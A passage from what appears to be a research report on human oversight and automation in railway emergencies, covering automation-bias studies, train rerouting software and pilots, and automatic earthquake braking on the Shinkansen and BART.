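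Under management by exception, the person has to notice the problem without being asked. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths more freely and controllers would manage only the exceptions. They taught its rules to working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers before the experiment. The dilemma in their title also applies to railway dispatchers, who may overrule a decision that would have turned out well if they step in early, or run out of time if they wait for clear evidence.

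*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* summarizes an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) in which controllers either actively controlled or only monitored the same simulated traffic. In heavy traffic, they took almost twice as long to detect a conflict when monitoring.

How much a delay in noticing a problem matters depends on the action. In the smoke example, the dispatcher had a little over 80 seconds to stop the train and 30 seconds to reroute it. If the dispatcher took 30 seconds instead of 15 to notice the problem, there would still be time to stop the train but not to reroute it.

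None of these experiments directly compared approving each action with watching for exceptions, so they do not show which arrangement leads people to catch more mistakes.

### Taking over after automation fails

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Some researchers measure it by pausing a simulation and asking participants questions, such as where a particular train is. Others count mistakes that suggest a participant had lost track of the system.

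In an early experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. After the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Those who had worked with partial automation kept more situation awareness and found it easier to take over than those who had worked with full automation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a pattern from their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people generally performed better and had less workload while the automation worked, but performed worse after it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

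The meta-analysis measured the pattern with rank correlations. A value of +1 means performance always improves as automation increases, −1 means it always gets worse, and 0 means no consistent relationship. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a breakdown and −0.29 for situation awareness.

The effect was strongest when automation began to select actions as well as analyse information. In the six experiments that included this step, the averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Choosing an action seems to keep people familiar with the situation in a way that watching does not. This favours software that gathers information but lets the dispatcher choose the route if there is time.

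The −0.90 figure is less solid than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin group ran both. In one of them, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), people with more automation did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but did worse when they had to resume the task by hand. The wider set also contains exceptions, such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which linked more automation to better situation awareness and a higher workload.

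*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenged the lumberjack effect, the idea that people handle automation failures worse when more of the work is automated. Expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system, which had a manual version and three levels of automation. When a valve failed to close, operators did not handle it significantly worse with more automation.

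Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the procedure software did not, so nobody had to take over from faulty automation. They also question the study's measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew the current values. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real difference.

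The objection about the valve is convincing, but it also limits what a railway can learn from the meta-analysis. If a station is on fire and the software works, the dispatcher is in much the same position as the nuclear operators, and more automation may help. The lumberjack effect becomes relevant if the software fails or picks the wrong station. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to experts in complex workplaces.

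People can also need time to perform normally after they resume control. In test drives with automated cars, drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking over to return to normal driving. This figure does not transfer directly to dispatchers, who give instructions rather than steer, but it suggests that a trial should measure the time to a sound decision as well as the time to the first click.

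### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Experimenters can measure this bias by giving people an aid that is usually right and deliberately making the aid fail. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and an error of commission when they follow wrong advice from the aid despite other information that contradicts it.

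Another measure is how much information people look up before they accept the advice. Balfe and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators looked up less and intervened less when they had more automated support. Some reduction in checking is sensible when a system is very reliable, because the time may be better spent elsewhere. The reduction becomes a bias when people check less than the system's reliability justifies.

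Recent research on AI advice suggests that relying on it too little is at least as important a mistake as relying on it too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on people who answer questions together with a computer, cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, though this varied by context. It also cites evidence that judges ignore helpful AI recommendations on bail. In earlier studies, pilots sometimes responded late to cockpit alerts or did not follow the alerts' commands exactly.

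These findings weaken the assumption that people who work with automation mainly trust it too much, though they do not contradict the older experiments on automation bias. For a protective stop, too little trust is usually the worse mistake. In the worked example, rejecting an extra 1 per cent of real alarms adds about eleven times as much expected loss as accepting an extra 1 per cent of false ones. For rerouting, too much trust can also be serious, because a dispatcher who believes the alarm may accept a harmful route along with it.

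### What helped

A forced pause can reduce over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who rated their trust in an AI system above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before making their final decision. They relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. A ten-second delay before the recommendation did not help another group, who saw a message that the AI was "thinking" whenever their trust was below 5. The two groups differed in trust as well as timing, but the first group could examine the recommendation while they waited.

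A ten-second pause would use up more than half of the 19 seconds available in the earlier landslide example, so it is a poor fit for urgent stops, though it would suit release decisions.

Explanations have mixed effects. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which explanations led some people to defer blindly to the AI instead of examining its suggestion. *Adjust for Trust* suggests matching the explanation to the person's level of trust as a possible remedy. Giving reasons for the recommendation when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high improved both reliance and accuracy. In the smoke example, a dispatcher who tends to accept every proposed route could see the strongest reason against this one, such as crowding at the other station.

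People also need to see what the automation is doing. Lecture slides from NASA recommend transparency to support situation awareness and reduce the problems caused by failures. The British observations also support transparency, since the dispatchers who intervened least were more likely to say that the system made clear what it was going to do. A rerouting system could display its next few moves and every train they affect, which would help supervisors notice unexpected actions like those that Olson and Sarter's pilots missed.

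Practice in handling automation failures is often recommended, and earlier research found that it affects how people perform with automation. But none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so they cannot show how much of the performance loss after a breakdown it would prevent.

Partial automation can keep dispatchers active while relieving them of some work. In the London experiment, repeating routes achieved most of the improvement in timetable scores with a smaller jump in workload. Full automation had the advantage of continuing to set routes in the unaffected parts of the area after the platform closed. An emergency design could combine the two by having the software route distant trains while the dispatcher handles those near the fire.

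### New trials with railway and air traffic staff

AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for railways, air traffic and electricity grids, is preparing tests that are closer to the decisions this report covers. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe two arrangements for railways. In one, the AI detects problems and changes train movements by itself, while supervisors adjust its settings. In the other, people and the AI both suggest changes and check each other's proposals. For power grids, the paper uses a "last time to decide", the moment when the time available for a decision runs out.

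CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a project report covering the year to September 2025, sets out 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures. The project had also developed "what-if" displays that help operators understand their options, and procedures to measure workload, trust and user experience. The report contains no results from dispatchers or controllers, so it cannot yet confirm or weaken the older findings. The AI-on-Demand Platform lists the project as running until the end of March 2027.

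*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail, 2026) used a simulation with several people in different roles to study trains that drive themselves between stations with a driver still on board. It covers traffic controllers as well as drivers, but it examines the introduction of automatic driving, not the choice of an emergency response.

### How far the results apply to real emergencies

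Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about rare mistakes. In the earlier worked example, immediate action was better than even an instant review if dispatchers rejected more than 7.2 per cent of real alarms. Suppose a trial gives six dispatchers one real alarm each, and all six accept it. The true rejection rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, because at that rate all six would accept the alarm one time in 20. To rule out a rate of 7.2 per cent with the same confidence, 41 dispatchers would each have to accept a real alarm, with no rejections.

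The participants in these experiments are often unlike control-room staff. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, usually with a task they had only just learned. Professionals may recognise a wrong decision sooner, but they may also have seen the system be right for years. Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

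Volunteers also know that a researcher is watching and that something will probably go wrong, which should make them more alert than usual. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study faced a conflict in every descent and still missed many of the conflicts. Pilots who faced one conflict in a thousand flights would probably miss a larger share.

Emergencies are also far more frequent in experiments than on the job. The London dispatchers had a platform closure in every half-hour run, equivalent to 16 in an eight-hour shift. A real dispatcher may work for years without a station fire and then have to recognise one among many false alarms. To reproduce those conditions, researchers would have to hide a staged alarm in months of ordinary work, and on a live railway a convincing alarm could stop real trains.

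## Tests of software that reroutes trains

Rerouting software is easier to test than a dispatcher's reaction to a rare alarm, because a simulator can close one track after another without stopping a real train. Developers have tried the software on invented networks, on models of real lines and, in Germany, alongside dispatchers at work. Nearly all of these tests deal with late trains and closed tracks. They measure how many trains arrive and how late, which is weak evidence about whether the software would send a train somewhere safe during a fire.

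### The rerouting problem

*DISPLIB* (Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of dispatching problems, models the railway as a set of track sections that only one train can occupy at a time. Each train has a choice of routes, and each route is a list of sections with a minimum running time for each. A rerouting plan gives every train a route and a time to enter each section on it.

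Rerouting trains is difficult because of either-or constraints. Suppose trains X and Y both need a stretch of single track that takes 4 minutes to cross, and they enter it at times x and y. Either X goes first and y ≥ x + 4, or Y goes first and x ≥ y + 4. The software has to make this choice for every pair of trains that might need the same section, and each choice affects the others. Ten trains that all need one section form 45 pairs, and they can pass through it in more than 3.6 million orders.

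A choice that looks sensible for one train can block several. For example, a station in the middle of a single-track line has three tracks, and a fire has closed track 3. Train A is waiting on track 1 to go east. Train B, also eastbound, will arrive in 4 minutes. Train C is heading west and will occupy the line east of the station until it arrives in 5 minutes.

Letting B in is the obvious decision, because it arrives first and track 2 is free, but it causes a deadlock. A and B fill the station and cannot leave because C is on the eastern line, which they need, and C cannot enter because the station is full. Somebody has to reverse one of the trains to end the deadlock. If the eastern line runs through a tunnel, C's passengers have to wait in it.

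Holding B outside the station for about a minute would have avoided all this. C takes track 2, A leaves for the east, B moves into track 1, and C continues west. If track 3 had been open, C could have used it and B would not have had to wait.

Oriolo and Russo Russo (2024), in *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets*, call a situation "safe" if some sequence of moves gets every train to its destination, and "bound to deadlock" if every sequence ends with trains stuck. The example is safe until B enters track 2. In their model, a computer can quickly tell the two situations apart if every location has room for at least two trains, because it only has to look for a group of trains that are already stuck. If some locations have room for only one, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case. An emergency that closes one of a station's two tracks can therefore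 make the check harder when the dispatcher needs it.

Dispatchers on European railways rarely cause deadlocks, according to *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction* (Luteberget, 2021). Deadlocks are a bigger problem in North America, where freight trains can be too long for the places where they would have to pass each other. Luteberget estimates that a warning program has to produce a result within 10 seconds to a minute to be useful, because the trains keep moving.

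### Automatic route setting

The simplest rerouting software follows fixed rules. Automatic route setting, which needs no approval for each request, uses a priority rule to decide which train goes first when two need the same junction. The idea is decades old. Hitachi's first computerised traffic control system went into service on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen in 1972, according to *Railway Traffic Management Systems by Machine Learning* (Toyama, Kobayashi and colleagues).

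Most rule-based methods for resolving conflicts consider two trains at a time, for example in the order in which the conflicts will occur. According to *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025), each solution can create a new conflict further on, and the quality of the resulting plan is hard to measure. In the three-train example, "first come, first served" leads directly to the deadlock.

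Designers can add a rule to prevent deadlocks. *Ten Diverse Formal Models for a CBTC Automatic Train Supervision System* (2018) describes software for eight trains that counts how many are inside each of two critical areas. The software holds a train if its entry would push an area's count over a limit. The design can reach only 1,636,535 states, few enough for a computer to check them all for deadlocks.

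A similar counter would work in the example. If it allows at most two trains in total on tracks 1 and 2 and the eastern line, A and C already fill the area and B has to wait. If A takes 6 minutes to clear the eastern line, B waits 7 minutes instead of 1, although the shorter wait would also have been safe.

The safe limit also depends on the layout. With track 3 open, the area can hold three trains, so an engineer would probably have set the limit at three. Unless somebody lowers it after the fire closes track 3, the rule lets B in and causes the deadlock. Such problems may help explain why the British dispatchers surveyed by Balfe and colleagues thought route setting performed badly during disruption.

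### Mathematical optimisation

An optimisation program considers all the trains together. It writes the rules of the railway as equations and inequalities, gives each plan a cost, and searches for the plan with the lowest one. Each either-or choice becomes a switch, z, that can be 0 or 1. For trains X and Y, whose routes are already fixed in this simplified version, the two constraints are:

y ≥ x + 4 − M(1 − z)

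x ≥ y + 4 − Mz

M is a number much larger than any time in the plan. When z is 1, the first line makes Y wait for X, and the second line is true whatever the trains do. When z is 0, the second line makes X wait for Y, and the first is true whatever the trains do. The solver, a general-purpose program for such problems, tries different combinations of values for variables such as z. It can discard a whole group of combinations at once if it proves that no plan in the group could beat the best one found so far.

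Timing constraints alone would allow A and C to escape their deadlock by swapping tracks at the same instant. Kloster and colleagues prevent this by making the program put all the movements in a single order, so that one train has to leave a section before the next can enter it.

Rerouting software usually tries to minimize delay, sometimes with a larger penalty for long delays or cancelled trains. The same mathematics could be used in an emergency. The model in *DISPLIB* allows a latest time for any movement, so a planner could require a train to be out of a tunnel within six minutes. However, the test problems in the collection come from ordinary dispatching, and its competition ranked plans based on delay penalties.

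That competition, which ended in April 2025, showed that large problems are still hard to solve. The collection has 112 problems, each with between 4 and 505 trains, drawn from Norwegian and Swiss railways and from the suppliers Siemens and Wabtec. Teams could use up to ten minutes of computing time per problem, although real dispatching usually allows only one or two. Only a few teams found workable plans for every problem, and none found the best possible plan for all of them.

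Systems built for control rooms therefore cover a smaller area and accept a plan that is good enough. DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's tracks, is testing ADA-PMB, the assistant that Zieger and Richta describe. The program takes a snapshot of the traffic and works out each train's possible routes and speeds. A solver then has 60 seconds to find a plan. To save time, the program gives it hints from the previous plan and from a machine-learning model trained on earlier solutions. Afterwards the program adjusts the plan for any changes since the snapshot and turns it into recommendations, such as a different track or order of trains.

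ADA-PMB uses a plan only if the solver can prove that it is within 10 per cent of the best possible one. For example, if the plan causes 100 minutes of delay and the solver has proved that any plan would cause at least 92, the gap is 8 per cent. According to Zieger and Richta, a typical target is for nine in ten runs to meet this standard at peak times. A major emergency creates many conflicts at once, which makes the problem harder, so the dispatcher may be more likely to get no recommendation.

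*Real Time Intelligence* (Europe's Rail, 2026), a set of posters from a demonstration event held by the EU's rail research programme, includes a simulation of the Saint-Lazare station in Paris, which has 27 platforms and about 100 trains an hour. Researchers from the French railway SNCF and Gustave Eiffel University let an optimisation program control the simulated traffic and update its plan as conditions changed. In this and a second complex case, average delay fell by 50 to 60 per cent compared with trains that kept to their original plan, and the improvement remained considerable when the program received imprecise data. However, real dispatchers would also have changed the original plan.

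### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program controls simulated trains, receives a reward when they do what its designers want, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training can take thousands of runs. Once trained, the program can choose its next actions quickly, without searching through complete plans.

Deutsche Bahn's version uses a single model, trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, to control each train separately. At each step, the model takes in data on the train's surroundings and a summary of the wider network, then sets the train's speed and the position of the next points. The simulator enforces the safety rules, and the sequence of settings becomes the new timetable.

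*Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025), from the German railway's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, reports tests on a model of the network around Magdeburg. At a single busy station, the software brought every train through. On the larger network, with up to 41 trains, it completed 94 per cent of train runs, and the figure was the same when the researchers closed a busy track and forced some trains to take another route. The closed tracks were different from those in the training runs, so the software had not simply memorised the detours. It always produced a timetable in less than 30 seconds.

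The baseline was a program that sent each train along a possible route as fast as it could, without coordinating it with the others. It completed only 16 per cent of train runs after a closure on the larger network. This is a weak baseline because dispatchers and optimisation programs coordinate trains.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland uses computing times for its comparison with stronger methods, and says classical methods take over an hour for 35 trains. That can't be true of every method that doesn't use learning, because a search program in one of the 2026 demonstrations resolved conflicts among up to 79 trains in under 10 seconds. The two tests used different networks, and computing time also depends on how detailed the plan is and whether it must be proved optimal. A railway would have to run both programs on the same closures to know which was better.

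The German planner is due to enter operation for the first time in Stuttgart, from 2029. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, it will initially control the main S-Bahn line. The trains will drive themselves between stations with a driver on board.

In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) found that a program that learns everything at once gets a lot of practice at steering trains but little at deciding when they should depart, although a bad departure can jam the network. Their "semi-hierarchical" method uses two models. The first decides whether each train departs or waits. Once the train is moving, the second chooses at each junction whether to follow the planned route, take another one or stop.

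A search program explored many sequences of moves, and the models learned to imitate the decisions made for trains that reached their destinations. The researchers trained the routing model first, on gradually harder networks, and then kept it fixed while they trained the departure model.

The tests used Flatland, a simulator in which trains move across a grid of squares. *Flatland-RL* (2020), which introduced the simulator, acknowledges that Flatland simplifies real railways but reports that the Swiss railway adapted some of the best early methods to its own scheduling data. The tests had five levels, from 7 trains to 80, with random breakdowns and 50 runs at each level. They compared the method with four baselines: a program that always took the shortest route, two rule-based planning methods, and an earlier learning method.

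With 7 or 10 trains, one of the rule-based planners brought the most trains to their destinations, but the new method did best in heavier traffic. With 80 trains, it brought about half to their destinations, nearly twice as many as the other methods, and on average no more than four ended up in a deadlock. Many of the rest never set out. Castagna and colleagues ran all the trains at the same speed to make the traffic denser. Two of the older methods did worse than in their original tests, which had used mixed speeds, so part of the new method's lead may come from the uniform speed.

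In another experiment, which matters more for emergencies, they replaced the departure model with a simple rule and kept the learned routing model. This made little difference in light traffic, but in dense traffic deadlocks became about as common as with the program that always chose the shortest route. The software had therefore avoided deadlocks mostly by keeping trains off the network. When a fire starts in a tunnel, the trains in danger have already departed, and a dispatcher can hold back only the ones behind them.

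### Trains that negotiate

A different approach divides the decision among programs that each represent one train. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that uses no machine learning. Each program tries to reserve the track its train will soon need. If two reservations clash, a fixed rule decides between them, and another rule ensures that no train waits forever. A separate part of the system can adjust the settings of these rules within set limits, and it records every change.

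The dispatcher supervises by reading the reasons for each decision and changing the settings within limits. Because the rules are fixed, the same situation and settings always produce the same decision, which makes the system easier to audit than a trained model. CORDIS, reporting on the AI4REALNET project, describes a similar supervisory role in which a human "director" oversees programs that negotiate with one another.

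In five Flatland scenarios, every baseline run ended in deadlock, and almost no trains arrived. With negotiation, there were no deadlocks and every train arrived. The baseline was a deliberate stress test, so the result shows that negotiation can solve these scenarios, but not that it is better than a good optimisation program. In the four hard scenarios, a plain "first come, first served" rule for settling clashes finished sooner than the more elaborate rule and was just as reliable. Ließner and colleagues conclude that the reservations and the protection against endless waiting were mainly responsible for the improvement. Their tests had no real signalling, timetable or dispatchers, so nobody has yet measured how well a person can supervise the negotiation.

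Naldini, Oddi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-organizing railway traffic management*, tested negotiation on a detailed model of a real line, between Segrate and Ospitaletto in northern Italy. It works in five steps:

1. Each train identifies its neighbours, meaning the trains that could get in its way in the near future.
2. It uses an optimisation program to draw up several plans for itself and these neighbours.
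3. The trains exchange plans and check which ones fit together.
4. They repeatedly revise their choices until they agree.
5. The control centre merges the chosen plans and repairs any remaining conflicts.

This method produced less total delay than a leading program that optimised all the traffic centrally, a much harder baseline to beat than a planner that cannot coordinate trains. Naldini and colleagues attribute the result to the neighbourhoods, which divide one large problem into small ones. A follow-up, *Effects of Social Interactions in Self-Organising Railway Traffic Management* (2026), also finds that this division keeps the computation manageable and the overall plan coherent.

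Each train can also give its own delay more weight than its neighbours' delays. That suits competing train companies, which may not want to reveal what a delay costs them. In a fire, it could lead a train to reject a short wait that would let another train leave the smoke, so the railway would have to set the weights itself. The paper covers only small deviations from the timetable. Naldini and colleagues treat major disruptions separately because several organisations have to agree on the changes, as they would after a station fire.

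### Language models as dispatching assistants

Language models are newer to this work, and researchers have mostly tested them on answering questions about transport data. The review *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) describes TransitGPT, which answers questions about a published timetable by writing and running computer code. On 100 tasks, GPT-4o answered 74 per cent correctly, and 90 per cent when it received examples and could correct its code after an error. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But the test used a fixed timetable, so even a better model's score would not show how well it handles live train positions.

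Another review, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), covers road traffic signals. It finds support for using language models to interpret incidents, explain decisions and suggest strategies, but not for the claim that they control traffic better than specialised programs.

The closest railway test is a demonstration by the Spanish supplier ENYSE, described in a poster from Europe's Rail. One language model, the Solver, proposes ways to resolve a conflict between trains, and a second, the Critic, challenges them. The system delivers solutions ranked by delay in less than a minute. A controller must validate a solution before it is used. The poster gives no error rate, and tests at depots and terminal stations were still under way.

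A second model may catch careless mistakes, but two similar models may miss the same errors. Ordinary software can check much of a timetable more reliably. *DISPLIB*, for instance, comes with a program that checks whether a plan obeys all the rules of its problem. A language model could propose plans freely if such a program rejected every plan that put two trains on the same section of track at the same time.

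### Pilots and who approves the plan

The systems closest to use differ most in what happens after the computer has found a plan.

| System | Test | Time or result | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-PMB (DB InfraGO) | Live pilot in six areas of Germany | Up to 60 seconds for the solver | Yes, the dispatcher and then the signal setter |
| Hitachi's timetable recovery | Data from Sydney's T4 line | About 10 seconds | Not specified |
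| ÖBB (Austria) | Simulation with up to 79 trains | Under 10 seconds | No, it acts after a countdown unless the dispatcher intervenes |
| Mermec (Italy) | Evaluation by the Italian infrastructure manager | Rated intuitive; kept to operating constraints | Yes in semi-automatic mode, except in emergencies; no in fully automatic mode |
| INDRA | Laboratory test with Estonian data | Resolved conflicts until traffic was stable | No, while automatic resolution is switched on |
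| Siemens | Norwegian line from Narvik to Bjørnfjell | Up to 20 seconds for a two-hour plan | The dispatcher decides, with the plan as advice |
| ENYSE | Test environment with Spanish data | Less than a minute | Yes |
| SNCF and Gustave Eiffel University | Simulation of Saint-Lazare and another area | 50 to 60 per cent less delay | No, the simulation was fully automatic |

The German pilot is the only one in the table that the sources describe as part of daily operations. Its six areas handle between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. The dispatcher reads each recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains on the main display and, if it seems reasonable, telephones the signal setter, who controls the signals locally. Zieger and Richta write that because of these steps, some recommendations are never carried out, especially when there are many conflicts and staff are under great stress.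 DB InfraGO plans to put the recommendations into the main control system, where the dispatcher and the signal setter could both accept them with a click.

This weakness would be worse in an emergency, but it is partly caused by the use of telephone calls. Eliminating the calls would save time, and both people could still use their judgement.

Hitachi's system learns from records of how staff handled past disruptions. A rule-based program checks each plan the system produces and requests a new one if the plan breaks a traffic rule. In the trial, the system drew up a recovery timetable for a two-hour interruption, with far fewer passengers stuck for long periods in trains between stations. Toyama and colleagues describe the trial set-up as simple and live deployment as the next step. Learning from past decisions is a sensible way to capture experience that staff find hard to put into words,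 but it helps little with a kind of fire the railway has never had.

ÖBB's countdown gives the dispatcher time to veto the software's solution. The conflict appears on a map, and the dispatcher can pause the automation, compare other solutions and confirm one with two clicks. In the smoke example, the dispatcher had 30 seconds to reroute the train. If the software takes 10 seconds to compute a plan, a person has 20 seconds to review it. If it takes 20 seconds, the person has 10, and if it takes 60, the plan arrives too late. A railway could save time by preparing detours in advance, or by having the software replan the nearest trains first.

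Mermec's semi-automatic mode requires approval in ordinary conflicts but acts without it in emergencies. This makes sense if a late decision is worse than a mediocre one. But it also means the software acts alone in the situations it has handled least often, when a harmful route could do the most damage. The poster does not define an emergency or distinguish between stopping a train and rerouting it.

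INDRA's system also takes over to resolve conflicts when many arise at once. It returns control to the dispatcher once traffic is stable, because the dispatcher can draw on experience to find a wider range of solutions. The dispatcher then has to understand a timetable that the software has just rearranged.

In a Swedish simulation, four dispatchers each worked through one disruption with a decision support system and one without it. They performed better and had less work handling orders with the system. A Dutch simulation with 28 operators linked traffic management software to trains that partly drive themselves. The controllers' workload rose, which the researchers attributed to mismatched procedures and to software that gave too little help with decisions. Both results come from posters published by Europe's Rail, and neither simulation tested an emergency evacuation.

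Some tools help with the response without moving any trains. Europe's Rail's *Enhancing Railway Disruption Management* describes one that lists the steps for dealing with failed equipment and lets the operator trigger them from the same screen. Another calculates how many buses or taxis are needed to replace cancelled trains. After a diversion, this calculation could matter as much as the new route, because several hundred passengers would be at a station they had not planned to visit.

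### What the interlocking does not check

All of these programs can make mistakes without causing a collision, as long as their requests go through a working interlocking, which blocks conflicting routes. A railway can therefore experiment with a planner that nobody can fully explain.

The interlocking checks each route as far as the next signal or two, so it does not detect when a series of safe moves leads to a deadlock. It normally keeps trains out of an occupied platform. But if a stranded train blocks the line just beyond an empty platform, the interlocking can still let a second train into that platform, where it may get stuck.

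It will also accept a route to a platform full of smoke or people. Dispatchers sometimes rely on this, for instance to divert a runaway train, but it also means that software could set a dangerous route by mistake without being blocked.

ADA-PMB already imports a list of out-of-use tracks and plans around them, so it could avoid a dangerous station if the danger were entered on that list. A smoky platform, for example, would have to be listed before the solver took its snapshot. If the fire service knew about the smoke but nobody had entered it, the program could recommend the station as the quickest way out.

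## Operating records of trains that stop automatically

Stopping a train is simpler to automate than rerouting it, and railways have let equipment stop trains without human approval for decades. Unlike emergency rerouting software, these systems have been through real earthquakes and false alarms. Their records are almost entirely about stopping and slowing trains. People have usually made the decision to let trains run again.

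### How earthquake braking works

An earthquake sends out a fast primary wave (P-wave), which rarely causes damage, and a slower secondary wave (S-wave), which shakes the ground much harder. The S-wave usually arrives between a few seconds and several dozen seconds after the P-wave, as Sawaji, Sasaki and Matsubara explain in *The Appliance of Science*. Earthquake braking uses this gap, and it also uses sensors near the epicentre, whose electronic signals reach the railway long before either wave.

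The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2013) describes the system on the Shinkansen (bullet train) lines of the East Japan Railway Company, JR East:

1. A seismograph on the coast or beside the track detects the P-wave.
2. The system estimates where the earthquake is and how large it is.
3. If it expects shaking strong enough to damage railway structures, it tells electrical substations to cut the power to the trains.
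4. Each train detects the loss of power and applies its emergency brake.

A second trigger works without any estimate. If a seismograph measures shaking above a fixed level, the system cuts the power straight away.

No person approves any of this, and the dispatcher is not involved until the trains are braking. Cutting the power is also the command to brake, so a supply failure stops the trains too, much as a broken wire in a track circuit does. But a train without power cannot drive out of a tunnel or off a viaduct.

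The amount of warning depends heavily on where the sensors are. Suppose an earthquake starts 170 km from a railway and 50 km from a seismograph. At typical speeds of 6 km/s for the P-wave and 3.5 km/s for the S-wave, the P-wave reaches the seismograph after 8 seconds. If the estimate takes 2 seconds, and the power cut and brakes take another 3, the trains start braking 13 seconds after the earthquake begins. The S-wave reaches the railway after 49 seconds, about 35 seconds after the trains start braking.

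If the system skipped the estimate and waited for the S-wave to reach the same seismograph, the trains would still have 31 seconds before the strong shaking. With a seismograph only beside the railway, they would have 15 seconds if the system used the P-wave and none if it waited for the S-wave. In an earthquake 20 km directly below the line, the strong shaking would arrive in less than 6 seconds, but the brakes would take more than 8 seconds to go on.

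Human review is unsuitable here because a train at 270 km/h needs more than a minute to stop. In most earthquakes, it will still be moving when the shaking arrives, and every second of review leaves it about 4 km/h faster at that point. By contrast, a delay in the earlier landslide example did no harm until the available time ran out.

Automatic systems have to stop trains quickly without stopping them needlessly. On the Tokaido Shinkansen, which Central Japan Railway runs, a system installed in 1992 took three seconds from detecting an earthquake's P-wave to sending the signal, according to the magazine Nipponia. It sometimes stopped trains for very small jolts. A new version in 2004 cut the time to two seconds and caused fewer needless stops because it estimated the shaking better. A train at 270 km/h travels 75 metres in the second saved.

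### The Shinkansen in 2011 and 2022

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 began off Japan's Pacific coast at 14:46:18, with its epicentre about 172 km from the railway at Sendai. The seismograph on the island of Kinkazan detected the first waves at about 14:46:39, but the system's estimate from these waves was too low to trigger a power cut. At about 14:47:03, the shaking at Kinkazan passed the fixed limit of 120 cm/s², roughly an eighth of the acceleration of gravity, and a substation cut the power almost immediately.

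So the cruder trigger started the braking. A better estimate might have started it up to 20 seconds sooner, enough time to slow a train by about 80 km/h.

JR East (2011) reported that the seismograph detected the earthquake 12 to 15 seconds before shaking strong enough to require a stop reached the Sendai area. Sawaji and colleagues reported that emergency braking began about 10 seconds before that shaking. The figures are compatible because the brakes took about three seconds to act after the power cut.

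Ten passenger trains were between stations on the heavily shaken stretch from Utsunomiya to Morioka. All ten stopped without derailing, including six that were travelling at 267 to 272 km/h when the power went off.

Ten seconds of warning alone cannot explain this result. A test train near Sendai station slowed from 72 to 15 km/h in 14 seconds, a deceleration of about 1.1 m/s². At that rate, a train travelling at 270 km/h would still have been going about 230 km/h when the shaking reached the level for a stop. Sawaji and colleagues report that two trains had slowed from about 270 to about 100 km/h some 70 seconds before the strongest shaking. The earthquake was unusually long because parts of a fault zone about 400 km long broke one after another, so the trains had more time to slow down than they would have had in a shorter earthquake.

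The test train derailed at about 14 km/h, when two axles of its fourth car came off the rails, but none of the 13 people on board was hurt. At that speed the train had about 4 per cent of the kinetic energy it had when the brakes went on. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the low speed probably limited the damage, as did a guide under the train that keeps a derailed car close to the rails. The staff got off more than six hours after the train stopped.

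To get earlier warnings, JR East then expanded its network from 97 seismographs to 127 (JR East, 2012). It also added the national weather agency's earthquake notices to the system.

In March 2022, another earthquake derailed a passenger train on the same line. The Nation's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake's 2nd jolt* reports that 16 of the train's 17 cars came off the rails, 14 of them with every wheel off. An investigator's early view was that the train derailed just before or after it stopped, possibly in a second jolt. If that is right, the brakes had already removed nearly all of the train's speed, and no dispatcher would have done better. A protective stop reduces the speed at which a train derails, but an earthquake can still shake a stationary train off the track.

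### BART slows its trains instead of stopping them

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the railway around San Francisco, gets earthquake warnings from ShakeAlert, a system the US Geological Survey manages for California, Oregon and Washington. A BART server calculates the expected shaking on the Modified Mercalli scale, which runs from I (not felt) to XII (total destruction). If the result is above IV, the server automatically sends trains a command to slow down, according to BART.

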